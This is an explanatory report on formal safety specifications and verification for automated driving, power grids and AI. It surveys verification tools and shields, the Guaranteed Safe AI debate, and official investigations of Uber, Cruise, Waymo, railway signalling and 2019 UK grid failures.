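The check needs a prediction of where other vehicles will be. Lin and colleagues tried two kinds, one using each vehicle's most likely path and a worst-case one covering every movement the vehicles could make within assumed limits. They compared both with DiLu, an earlier system that relies on language models to check its decisions. Each percentage in the table comes from 30 simulated motorway runs of about six seconds.

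| System | No collision, lighter traffic | No collision, dense traffic, four lanes | No collision, dense traffic, five lanes | Time steps spent on the backup plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93% | 53% | 77% | none available |
| SanDRA, likely paths | 83% | 73% | 83% | 7% |
| SanDRA, likely paths and traffic rules | 100% | 97% | 100% | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, worst case | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4–8% |
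| SanDRA, worst case and traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 26–27% |

When the cars planned around the likely paths of other vehicles, they sometimes crashed because those vehicles behaved differently from the prediction and left them no safe action. The worst-case version had no collisions, but ninety short runs are weak evidence about rare accidents, so the case for this version rests mainly on the analysis behind it.

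Adding traffic rules made the car brake much more often, mostly because the simulations began with vehicles closer together than the rules allow. Even then, the car followed all the rules for an average of only about 20 of the 30 time steps.

Lin and colleagues state that the strength of the guarantee depends on the predictions. The worst-case version covers all behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules and physical limits, so it doesn't cover a driver who breaks those rules. Calculating the exact set of reachable states is generally infeasible, so the software uses a slightly larger set. If that set is empty, the action is certainly unsafe, but if it isn't, it might contain only states the car can't reach. So a planner still has to find a path the car can drive, and the backup plan has to be ready in case it finds none.

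The language model adds little to safety in this design, because checking all 12 possible pairs of actions is faster than waiting for the model's answer. The model helps choose among the actions, such as when to change lanes.

### Searching for broken rules

When a proof attempt fails, engineers may not know whether the system is unsafe or the proof is just too hard. They can also search for a counterexample, which is a concrete situation in which the system breaks a rule. Any counterexample they find shows them what to fix. If the search finds none, the system may still break the rule in a situation the search did not try.

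*A Systematic Framework to Identify Violations of Scenario-dependent Driving Rules* (2021) presents AVChecker, a tool that checks a driving system's code without driving the car. An engineer writes a traffic rule as a formula, and the tool extracts the relevant logic from the code, such as when the car stops. A solver, a program that looks for values that make formulas true, then searches for a situation in which the car follows its code and breaks the rule.

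For example, a rule might require the car to wait for anyone on a pedestrian crossing, while the code makes it wait only for people within 3 metres of its lane. The solver could then return a case in which a pedestrian is on the crossing but 4 metres from the lane.

AVChecker checked the code of two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, against 28 rules about crosswalks, traffic lights, stop signs and intersections. It found 19 violations, seven of which could create a severe risk of hitting a pedestrian or blocking traffic. The *AVChecker* repository lists Apollo 5.5 as the required version, so the results do not cover newer releases. Reading code also works best for logic that programmers wrote by hand, because a neural network that detects pedestrians has no line of code where a rule about crossings could be missing.

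Simulation tests the whole driving system, including its learned parts, but only in the situations chosen for simulation. *VioHawk* (2024) describes a tool that looks for situations in which the car breaks traffic law. The tool translates traffic laws into areas of the map that the car must not enter at a given moment, such as a junction while the light is red, and then changes the surrounding traffic to try to make the car enter them. On a benchmark of 42 known situations in which the Apollo driving system broke traffic laws, it reproduced between 3.1 and 13.3 times as many violations as existing tools.

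A search can be exhaustive if the model is small enough. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) divides a motorway into a grid, for example five cells long and three lanes wide, and lets vehicles move from cell to cell. A model checker can examine every possible sequence of moves on this grid for manoeuvres such as overtaking, but the cells are too coarse to show whether two cars are 2 or 10 metres apart. Tulcan and colleagues suggest using the method before a car is on the road, for instance to generate test cases.

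### A shield that looks one step ahead

Proofs and searches usually take place before a system is in use. A runtime shield works during operation, checking each action just before the system carries it out. Malik's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tests one on a simulated grid run by a learned agent. The formal safety condition is

loading of every line ≤ 1

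where the loading is the flow on a line divided by its rating. The shield simulates the result of each proposed action one step ahead and rejects the action if any line would exceed the limit. The table gives average results on a small grid with 14 buses, in runs of up to 200 steps.

| Conditions | Agent | Steps survived | Highest line loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No shield | 164.3 | 0.92 |
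| Normal | Shield | 187.6 | 0.89 |
| After a line failure | No shield | 50.4 | 1.21 |
| After a line failure | Shield | 158.0 | 1.14 |
| After a line failure | Shield and two-level agent | 200.0 | 0.85 |

The shield helped in both conditions, but after a line failure the shielded agent still exceeded the limit by 14% on average. The shield rejected about 24 actions per run, and each time the agent did nothing instead. Doing nothing does not remove an overload that the failure has already caused. The only other actions available were to disconnect individual lines.

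The two-level agent, which separates choosing a strategy from executing it, stayed within the limit on average. Its shield intervened only once in every four runs, so most of the improvement came from the agent's own choices. On a larger, 118-bus grid, even a single-level agent without a shield survived all 200 steps, so that test could not show whether a shield extends survival.

Checking only one step ahead does not keep a system in its safe set, the states from which it can still avoid breaking a limit. The car in the earlier example is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. If its shield checks only whether the car will hit the wall in the next tenth of a second, the car can hold its speed until it is 2 metres away. Every action up to that point passes the check, but the crash became unavoidable once the car was less than 40 metres from the wall.

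The same can happen on a grid with slow equipment. Suppose a line's loading rises by 2 percentage points every five minutes as evening demand grows, and only a generator that takes 20 minutes to start can relieve it. When the loading is 97%, the shield predicts 99% and lets the agent do nothing. Five minutes later, it predicts 101% and rejects inaction, but by the time the generator starts, the loading has reached 107%. To prevent the overload, the agent needed to start the generator while the line was still well within its limit.

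A shield can avoid this by predicting further ahead, or by allowing an action only if a backup plan remains available afterwards, as SanDRA does. Malik lists longer predictions as future work.

The condition also leaves out most of what makes a grid safe, including voltage, frequency and the N-1 criterion. The two parallel lines described earlier satisfy the condition even though they failed the N-1 test. A total blackout also satisfies it, because a line carrying no power has a loading of zero. The simulation ends a run when customers lose their supply, but that rule is not part of the formal condition.

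A shield's predictions are also only as accurate as its model of the grid. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) found that a similar shield blocked every unsafe command when its model matched the test grid, but let some through when the model overstated the line ratings.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that do much more than drive a car or run a grid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes the system's surroundings and how its actions affect them. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

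One argument for this approach is that a proof covers every situation in the model, including ones nobody has thought of, while a test shows what happens in only one. Another is that people would not have to trust the AI system that writes a proof, because a much simpler program can check the proof. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research on the approach. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, success would allow people to use AI safely in areas that now need constant human oversight.

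Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too many. For ACAS X, a model of two aircraft's movements and the pilot's reactions is enough to define a near-collision. A specification such as "the AI system causes no serious harm to people" would need a model of every way the system could affect people.

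### Objections about the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification works by deduction from a complete set of symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology do not have. Even if they did, it would be very hard to collect data accurate enough to apply the rules. Dickson compares the approach with the models structural engineers use to estimate how much force a bridge can withstand. These models are useful, but engineers do not treat them as proof that a bridge can never fall, and they add safety margins for what the models leave out.

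Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who proves that an AI system is safe according to a world model must still show that the model matches the world well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to put that effort into studying the possible threats directly.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on checking are fundamental as well as practical. According to Young, even simplified versions of the problem in which a system checks the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. NP-completeness is a limited obstacle because it concerns the hardest cases. Solvers like the one in AVChecker routinely handle practical examples of problems that are just as hard in theory.

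*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the original proposal's co-authors, names Dickson's essay and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantive critiques. One reply is that the definition does not require certainty. A limit on the probability of harm can allow for errors in the world model if someone can estimate their size. Such estimates are realistic for tyre grip, which engineers can measure, but much harder to make for how a society will respond to a new technology.

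A comment on Dickson's essay offers two more replies. The first is that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems from the start to be easy to verify. The second is that physicists have a complete formal account of the basic laws that govern everyday matter. The first reply is stronger. The safe regions for ACAS X, for instance, are much easier to analyse than the table itself, and a new system could use them from the beginning. The second reply helps less because the missing information is usually about particular things, such as how worn the brakes of the car ahead are, which cannot be worked out from the laws of particle physics alone.

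Hatfield-Dodds's objection also applies to ACAS X, where the proof reduced the question of whether the system's advice is safe to questions such as whether pilots react within five seconds. That was progress, because researchers can measure reaction times. The disagreement is therefore largely about which systems have surroundings that people can describe with a manageable number of measurable quantities. This is possible for two aircraft on a collision course, but doubtful for a general-purpose AI system with access to the internet.

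### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began as an attempt to put these ideas into practice, with £59 million in funding. It had three parts: tools for writing models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to help produce them; and applications. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

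One of the Oxford projects, SAGEflex, concerns a future British grid with millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Learned controllers would make local decisions for these devices while coordinating with one another. The university says industry doesn't use this technique because it lacks safety guarantees. The team planned to write safety specifications for it and to develop a graded set of test problems and a software platform.

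ARIA later stopped choosing teams for the second phase of the machine-learning part, shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, it explained that the latest models from AI companies had improved so quickly at software tasks that it expected many of the abilities it needed to be developed without its funding (ARIA, 2025).

Nora Ammann then took over leadership of the programme from David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields. Ammann's updated thesis, from May 2026, concentrates on better tools and on using them in cybersecurity. ARIA expects its first efforts to focus on cybersecurity and microelectronics.

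According to ARIA, eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help write proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Balancing supply and demand on the energy grid is still a possible demonstration.

The objections about modelling the physical world are weaker in these new areas. Engineers build chips and operating systems from written designs, so much of an accurate model already exists. Grid operators also have detailed records of their lines and generators, but they must forecast the weather and demand, and they may not know the settings of every inverter on their customers' roofs.

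## Road vehicle failures where a rule was missing or incomplete

Several driverless cars on public roads have met situations that their rules did not cover. Most of the public evidence comes from two US agencies, NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). NHTSA does not approve driverless technology in advance. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) explains that manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet NHTSA's standards. Manufacturers file a recall when they accept that a vehicle has a safety defect. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update. The NTSB investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

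Companies publish few of the detailed rules their cars follow, so it is often unclear whether an incident was a specification failure or an error in carrying out the rules.

### Uber, Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The person behind the wheel, who was there to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone.

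The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path partly from its class. For example, it predicted that a bicycle would continue along its lane. It assigned pedestrians a destination only if they were near a crosswalk, because the design did not account for people crossing elsewhere. Each time her class changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

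Uber programmed the software to wait one second before responding to a sudden hazard, in case of a false alarm. If the strongest braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent a collision, the software would slow the car gently and sound an alarm, and Uber relied on the person behind the wheel to intervene. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

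The emergency rules fit the definition of a specification failure because flawless software would have followed them too. They relied on the person in the car to watch the road, and the NTSB named that person's inattention as the probable cause. But faulty perception explains equally well why the car recognised the danger so late. The software could predict the path of a pedestrian outside a crosswalk from their measured speed, as long as it kept recognising them as a pedestrian. With perfect recognition, the car might have braked in time despite the gap in its design.

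Uber removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This replay is good evidence about this crash but not about other situations, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, before the changes had been tested much on the road.

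### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her beneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Pulling over is a common fallback action that clears the road after a minor collision. According to Cruise's recall filing, which covered 950 vehicles, the software mistook the impact for a side collision and therefore tried to leave the traffic lane. The rule did not account for the possibility of a person being under the car after a collision.

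Here too, a perception error explains the outcome about as well as a missing rule does. If the software had correctly identified what the car hit, its existing rules might have kept the car still. But those rules let the car move without first confirming that nobody was underneath. A rule requiring that confirmation would have protected the pedestrian despite the perception error.

Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay in place after a similar collision, and said the new version would have done so on 2 October. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company's driverless taxis never returned to service, so there is no record of how the change performed in traffic.

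### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Fortune reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

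Suppose the remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. If the cars send 30 a minute, none waits long, but if they send 50, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last has to wait five minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented, but any queue keeps growing while requests arrive faster than people can answer them.

If Waymo's account is right, this was a specification failure. The rule "ask, then wait" relied on the environment assumption that an answer would come quickly, so software that implemented the rule correctly would have waited just as long. Philip Koopman, one of the researchers who examined the physics behind RSS, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Both descriptions can be true, because the rule works only if enough people are available to answer.

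Other causes are possible. Smith speculated that the power cut might have interrupted the cars' radio links, or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo mentioned only the backlog in its explanation. Smith also noted that a year earlier, a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for such emergencies, so the missing fact was foreseeable.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and it promised better emergency procedures. Its announcement included no test results, and only another large power cut would properly test the change. The change also gives people fewer chances to correct the cars' mistakes, because the cars ask for help less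 often.

### Waymo and flooded roads, 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could slow for such water without stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

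Slowing down is sensible for a shallow puddle, and stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, but some water is too deep to cross at any speed. Because the car had detected the water, a specification failure is more likely here than in the Uber and Cruise cases. It is still not certain, because it is unclear from the filing whether the rules only required the car to slow down, or required it to stop and the software failed to do so. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank.

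As a first repair, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain from the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This works only if Waymo can predict where the water will be. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). The restrictions had therefore not solved the problem. At the time of the May filing, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

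### Waymo and freeway construction zones, 2026

Waymo also tried temporary restrictions on freeways. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction.

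NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the Phoenix events as a failure to recognise the closures, which is a perception problem. In the Bay Area events, according to the report, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second explanation would be a specification failure of the kind a badly ordered rulebook produces, since even a car that recognised the cones would have driven between them. The filing does not specify how many of the seven events each explanation covers.

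Waymo addressed both with new software that improved recognition, ranked construction zones above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. All of Waymo's driverless cars had the software by 29 June. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, one of the incidents behind California's freeway ban. The state regulator noted that this happened after Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The repair was therefore insufficient, though it may have prevented other incursions.

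Before the November incident, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo's first fixes for school buses, floods and construction zones had all failed in the same way. The company restored or continued service after a quick change, and more incidents followed. Koopman thinks temporary restrictions are hard to get right because nobody can track every hazard on the roads in real time. Koopman also asks whether a move towards end-to-end learned driving software has made the fixes harder. This is plausible, because learned software is harder to edit than written rules, but Waymo's filings do not settle the question.

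### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and Georgia has a similar law. In one of the best-known incidents, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street and halted, then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

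NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars drove on after stopping for school buses. The cars were designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. The requirement to keep out of the way wrongly took priority over the requirement to stay stopped.

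This was at least partly a specification failure, because the law requires a car to wait until the stop arm goes in even if the car really is in the bus's way. The ranking would therefore have been wrong even with perfect predictions. A mistaken prediction also contributed, since the car would have had less reason to think it was in the way if it had predicted correctly that the bus was not about to move. Waymo reported that the feature had existed earlier and caused this behaviour only after the August release, so a change to one part of the software exposed a gap in another. That explanation may be incomplete, because The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported six cases in the city's schools since May, and the August release cannot account for any that came before it.

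The repair gave staying stopped priority over keeping out of the way. These are the main events before and after it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release with the changed predictions |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| Early December 2025 | Waymo tests two cars around seven school buses in Austin |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall |
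| 11, 13 and 19 December 2025 | Waymo cars pass stopped buses in Austin |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

By mid-January, Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo's driverless cars for illegally passing school buses since the start of the school year. Its transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said the cars treated a bus like a stop sign, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A driver can stop at a stop sign and then go, but must stay stopped for a school bus while it is loading children.

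The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the January case. The empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

This case has a different explanation from the one in the recall. If the rule was to wait until a person confirmed that the signals were off, the immediate failure was the worker's wrong answer, and a correct answer would have prevented the violation. A stricter rule could have kept the car stopped until its own sensors detected that the arms were in, whatever the worker answered. That would guard against human error but could leave a car stuck behind a bus with a broken arm. The month before, NHTSA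 had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what criteria its cars and remote workers used to decide whether a car could pass a stopped bus.

The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and has not determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

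NHTSA's query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is strong evidence that the fix did not end the problem, but it does not show that the problem got worse, because Waymo's fleet grew and schools were watching more closely. Waymo responded that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, and citations are issued only if somebody records the violation and the police act on it.

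Human drivers pass school buses too, and five passed the same bus as the Waymo on 12 January. Austin's school police issued more than 7,000 violations in the period when Waymo received 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. A police official responded that about 98% of those who received one violation did not receive a second. Comparing repeat rates is a little unfair to Waymo, because it owns a whole fleet and most people own one or two cars. But the official's point is fair as a point about learning, because a software update should change every Waymo at once.

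A comparison with human drivers should use the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of these encounters a week and that it was confident they did better than human drivers. NHTSA has asked the company for the number of encounters, which outsiders would need to check Waymo's claim.

### How a low crash rate can hide a missing rule

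Waymo's overall crash record is much better than that of human drivers. In December 2025, the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians in the cities where it operates. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) noted that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that its cars are safer. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) gives Waymo's figures by November 2026 as 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The number of crashes can still rise as a fleet grows. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, while the newspaper's analysis of federal data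 found that crashes per million miles were falling.

A crash rate is an average over every situation a fleet meets. Each situation contributes

how often it happens × how likely it is to cause a crash

so even a very dangerous gap adds little if the situation is rare. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has 0.72, which is 82% fewer. The fleet then meets a new situation once every million miles, and because a rule is missing, it injures somebody in one case out of 100. Its rate rises from 0.72 to 0.73, which is still 82% below the human rate. If people would injure somebody in only one such case out of 10,000, the fleet is a hundred times as dangerous as they are in that situation.

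A large fleet often encounters rare situations. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in late 2025. At that rate, the imaginary gap would matter about a hundred times a year and cause about one injury. NHTSA used similar reasoning when it opened the school bus investigation after one reported incident. Given how far the cars were driving, it considered it highly likely that there had been earlier incidents.

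Some failures do not affect the crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions in the school bus incidents covered by its recall, and a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance does not add a crash either. Because it is an average, the crash rate also doesn't show that cars with the same software can fail together, as they did when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark, whereas large numbers of human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake on the same evening.

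We also cannot conclude from a list of recalls that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, replacing its cars with human-driven ones would lead to more injuries. This is a reason to restrict a fleet only where its rules are inadequate, as California did when it banned Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets.

A collision in Santa Monica shows how the choice of comparison can leave out a rule. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before the impact. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23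 km/h).

By this standard the car did well, because it reacted sooner than a person could. But the comparison puts the driver "in this same situation", so it does not test whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly. Equally hard braking over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed, so a car going slightly slower, at about 16 mph (26 km/h), would have stopped just before reaching the child. Children were arriving at school at the time, and NHTSA recorded other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Its investigation covers how the car is meant to behave near schools at such times, including how fast it drives.

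## Railway and grid failures where a rule was missing or incomplete

A signalling computer, train protection software, and the controls of generators and solar inverters are ordinary automatic control systems without machine learning. Their failures are still useful evidence about specifications because official investigators traced the written requirements in detail and compared them with what engineers built. Waymo's recall filings rarely allow that comparison.

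### The Cambrian line, 2017

Trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales have run without lineside signals since 2011. A control centre in Machynlleth radios each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, which appear on a screen in the cab. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) reports that four trains ran without the required temporary speed restrictions on the morning of 20 October 2017. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. The restriction was meant to give people at a level crossing time to see a train coming. If they can see 100 metres along the track, they have 12 seconds to get clear of a train at 30 km/h, but only 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h. There was no accident, and the driver reported the fault.

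The cause dated from the night before, when the computer that sends speeds to trains restarted itself. It was designed to do this for safety when there was a conflict over which train had permission to use a stretch of track, and it did so 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart kept the permanent speed limits but erased the temporary ones, so a second computer had to resend them. This time the second computer did not, probably because a corrupted database had stopped part of its software. The same part updated the signallers' screen, so the screen kept showing the restrictions from before the restart in green, as if they applied. The signallers compared the screen with a printed list, as their procedure required, and let trains run because the two matched.

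European requirements allowed the signalling system about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The second computer met a lower standard, and its designer, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. But the check helps only if the screen does not fail together with the upload. Suppose each fails after one restart in 1,000. If the two faults are independent, they coincide after one restart in a million, which is once in 100,000 years at ten restarts a year. If a single fault causes both, the check adds no protection and they coincide about once a century.

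The designers did write a rule for the screen. In simplified form, it was:

G (restriction shown → restriction in force)

Versions of this rule appear in the system requirements, the software requirements and the list of safety requirements, but none required the screen to get its data by a different route from the upload. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and engineers in Spain wrote the program. The investigators think the Spanish team probably did not know that the routes had to be separate. The test meant to confirm the rule did not cover a failure of the software itself.

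By the strict test, this was an implementation fault, because a perfect implementation of the written rule would have shown the restrictions as missing and the signallers would have noticed. But the requirements were also incomplete, because they omitted what must stay true when part of the software stops. A complete rule would have had to hold after any single fault, much as the N-1 criterion requires of a grid. Engineers could have met it with separate data routes or with a monitor that raised an alarm when the software stopped.

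Reviewers had a chance to find the gap. A high-speed line in France was to use the same equipment, and before it opened, its developers changed the design so that temporary restrictions stayed in place after a restart. They did this to spare track staff a check after every restart, but the change also happened to remove the flaw. The safety documents for the Welsh line relied on the French project as it was before this change, which neither Network Rail, the Welsh line's owner, nor the independent assessor knew about. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

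Staff deleted the database and overwrote the event logs while restoring the service, so the investigators could not confirm that corruption started the failure. They did reproduce the failure on a replica of the system, and the shared route was a weakness regardless of what stopped the software. Under the current procedure, staff use a separate data logger to check the restrictions after each restart, which provides the independence that the original check lacked. Simon French, the chief inspector, said in a statement published with the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's summary that digital railways need to detect their own failures and report them to the people who need to know.

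### Trains that stopped at 49 hertz

Two years after the Cambrian line fault, a single power disruption in Britain disabled a whole fleet of trains. At 16:52 on Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in Cambridgeshire. A gas power station, an offshore wind farm and many small generators then lost a total of at least 2,000 megawatts of output, according to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020). The grid operator was holding about 1,000 megawatts of fast reserve, enough to cover the loss of the largest single source at the time. Frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 hertz, and automatic equipment cut off more than a million customers. They all had power again within 45 minutes, but rail delays continued until Sunday.

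According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020), most electric trains kept running, but 29 trains of two types built by Siemens shut down within a fifth of a second of the grid frequency falling below 49.0 hertz.

The standard for railway power supplies allows the frequency to fall to 47 hertz, but according to a note in the standard, trains operate only between 49 and 51 hertz and may lose performance or disconnect their motors outside this range. Siemens used 49 hertz as its lower limit. Between 47 and 49 hertz, trains could therefore stop even though both they and the supply met their specifications. The regulator found no breach of the rules that would justify enforcement.

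The shutdown appears to have had a sound purpose, because the equipment that converts power from the overhead line can interfere with signalling circuits if the supply frequency is wrong. That danger ends when the frequency recovers. Siemens told the regulator that its original design stopped the converters below 49 hertz and restarted them automatically above 49.5. The frequency was below 49 for about 33 seconds and back at 50 within four minutes, so trains that worked this way would have lost power only briefly.

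The trains in service did not restart by themselves. The driver had to reset the system on trains with the older software, version 3.25, while those with version 3.27 needed a technician to come and connect a laptop. Siemens had made the newer version stricter because drivers could clear a shutdown without knowing its cause. If the cause was damaged equipment, restoring power could lead to a fire or an electric shock. Engineers therefore drew up a list of faults that only a technician could clear, and put low supply frequency on it.

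For a single train, this means one delay and one visit from a technician. Most faults on the list arise inside a train and seldom affect many trains at once. If each of 29 trains independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a fault on a given day, the chance of two or more having one that day would be about 1 in 2,500. But all the trains draw power from the same grid, so a low frequency affects them all at once. Eighteen technicians set out immediately, but there were too few of them for the number of stranded trains, and some trains were hard to reach. Waymo's remote workers fell behind in the same way during the San Francisco power cut.

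This is a clear specification failure, because the software did what its designers programmed it to do. According to the regulator, the designers do not seem to have given weight to the disruption, perhaps because the frequency so rarely falls this far. Siemens accepted that a temporary drop in frequency should not require a technician, and the regulator called for a software patch to remove that requirement.

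Official counts of the affected trains differ, even within the regulator's report. In one passage, 22 trains needed a technician and drivers restarted seven, while in the conclusion, 30 needed a technician. Passengers had to leave 30 trains according to one count and 23 according to another. These differences do not affect the explanation of the failure.

### Small generators that disconnect together

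Small generators also shut down that afternoon, as the trains did. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee estimates that generators connected to local networks lost between 1,300 and 1,500 megawatts over the whole event, possibly more than the large power stations did.

Many of these generators have to shut down if their local network becomes separated from the main grid. They cannot observe the separation directly, so some disconnect when the frequency changes by more than 0.125 hertz per second, because the frequency of a small separated network usually changes fast. But the frequency of the whole grid also falls fast after a large loss of generation, and the generators then disconnect even though their local network is still connected to the grid. This protection worked as intended on 9 August, but it removed between 350 and 430 megawatts, and each disconnection made the shortage worse.

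A rule for a single generator cannot prevent this. The grid also needs a rule about all of them:

for every disturbance: total power lost ≤ reserve

Small generators with the same threshold can disconnect together, like the ten solar farms in the earlier example, and a reserve sized for the largest single source may not cover their combined loss. About 200 megawatts of generation also shut down unexpectedly when the frequency reached 49 hertz, and the committee was concerned that some generators had incorrect settings.

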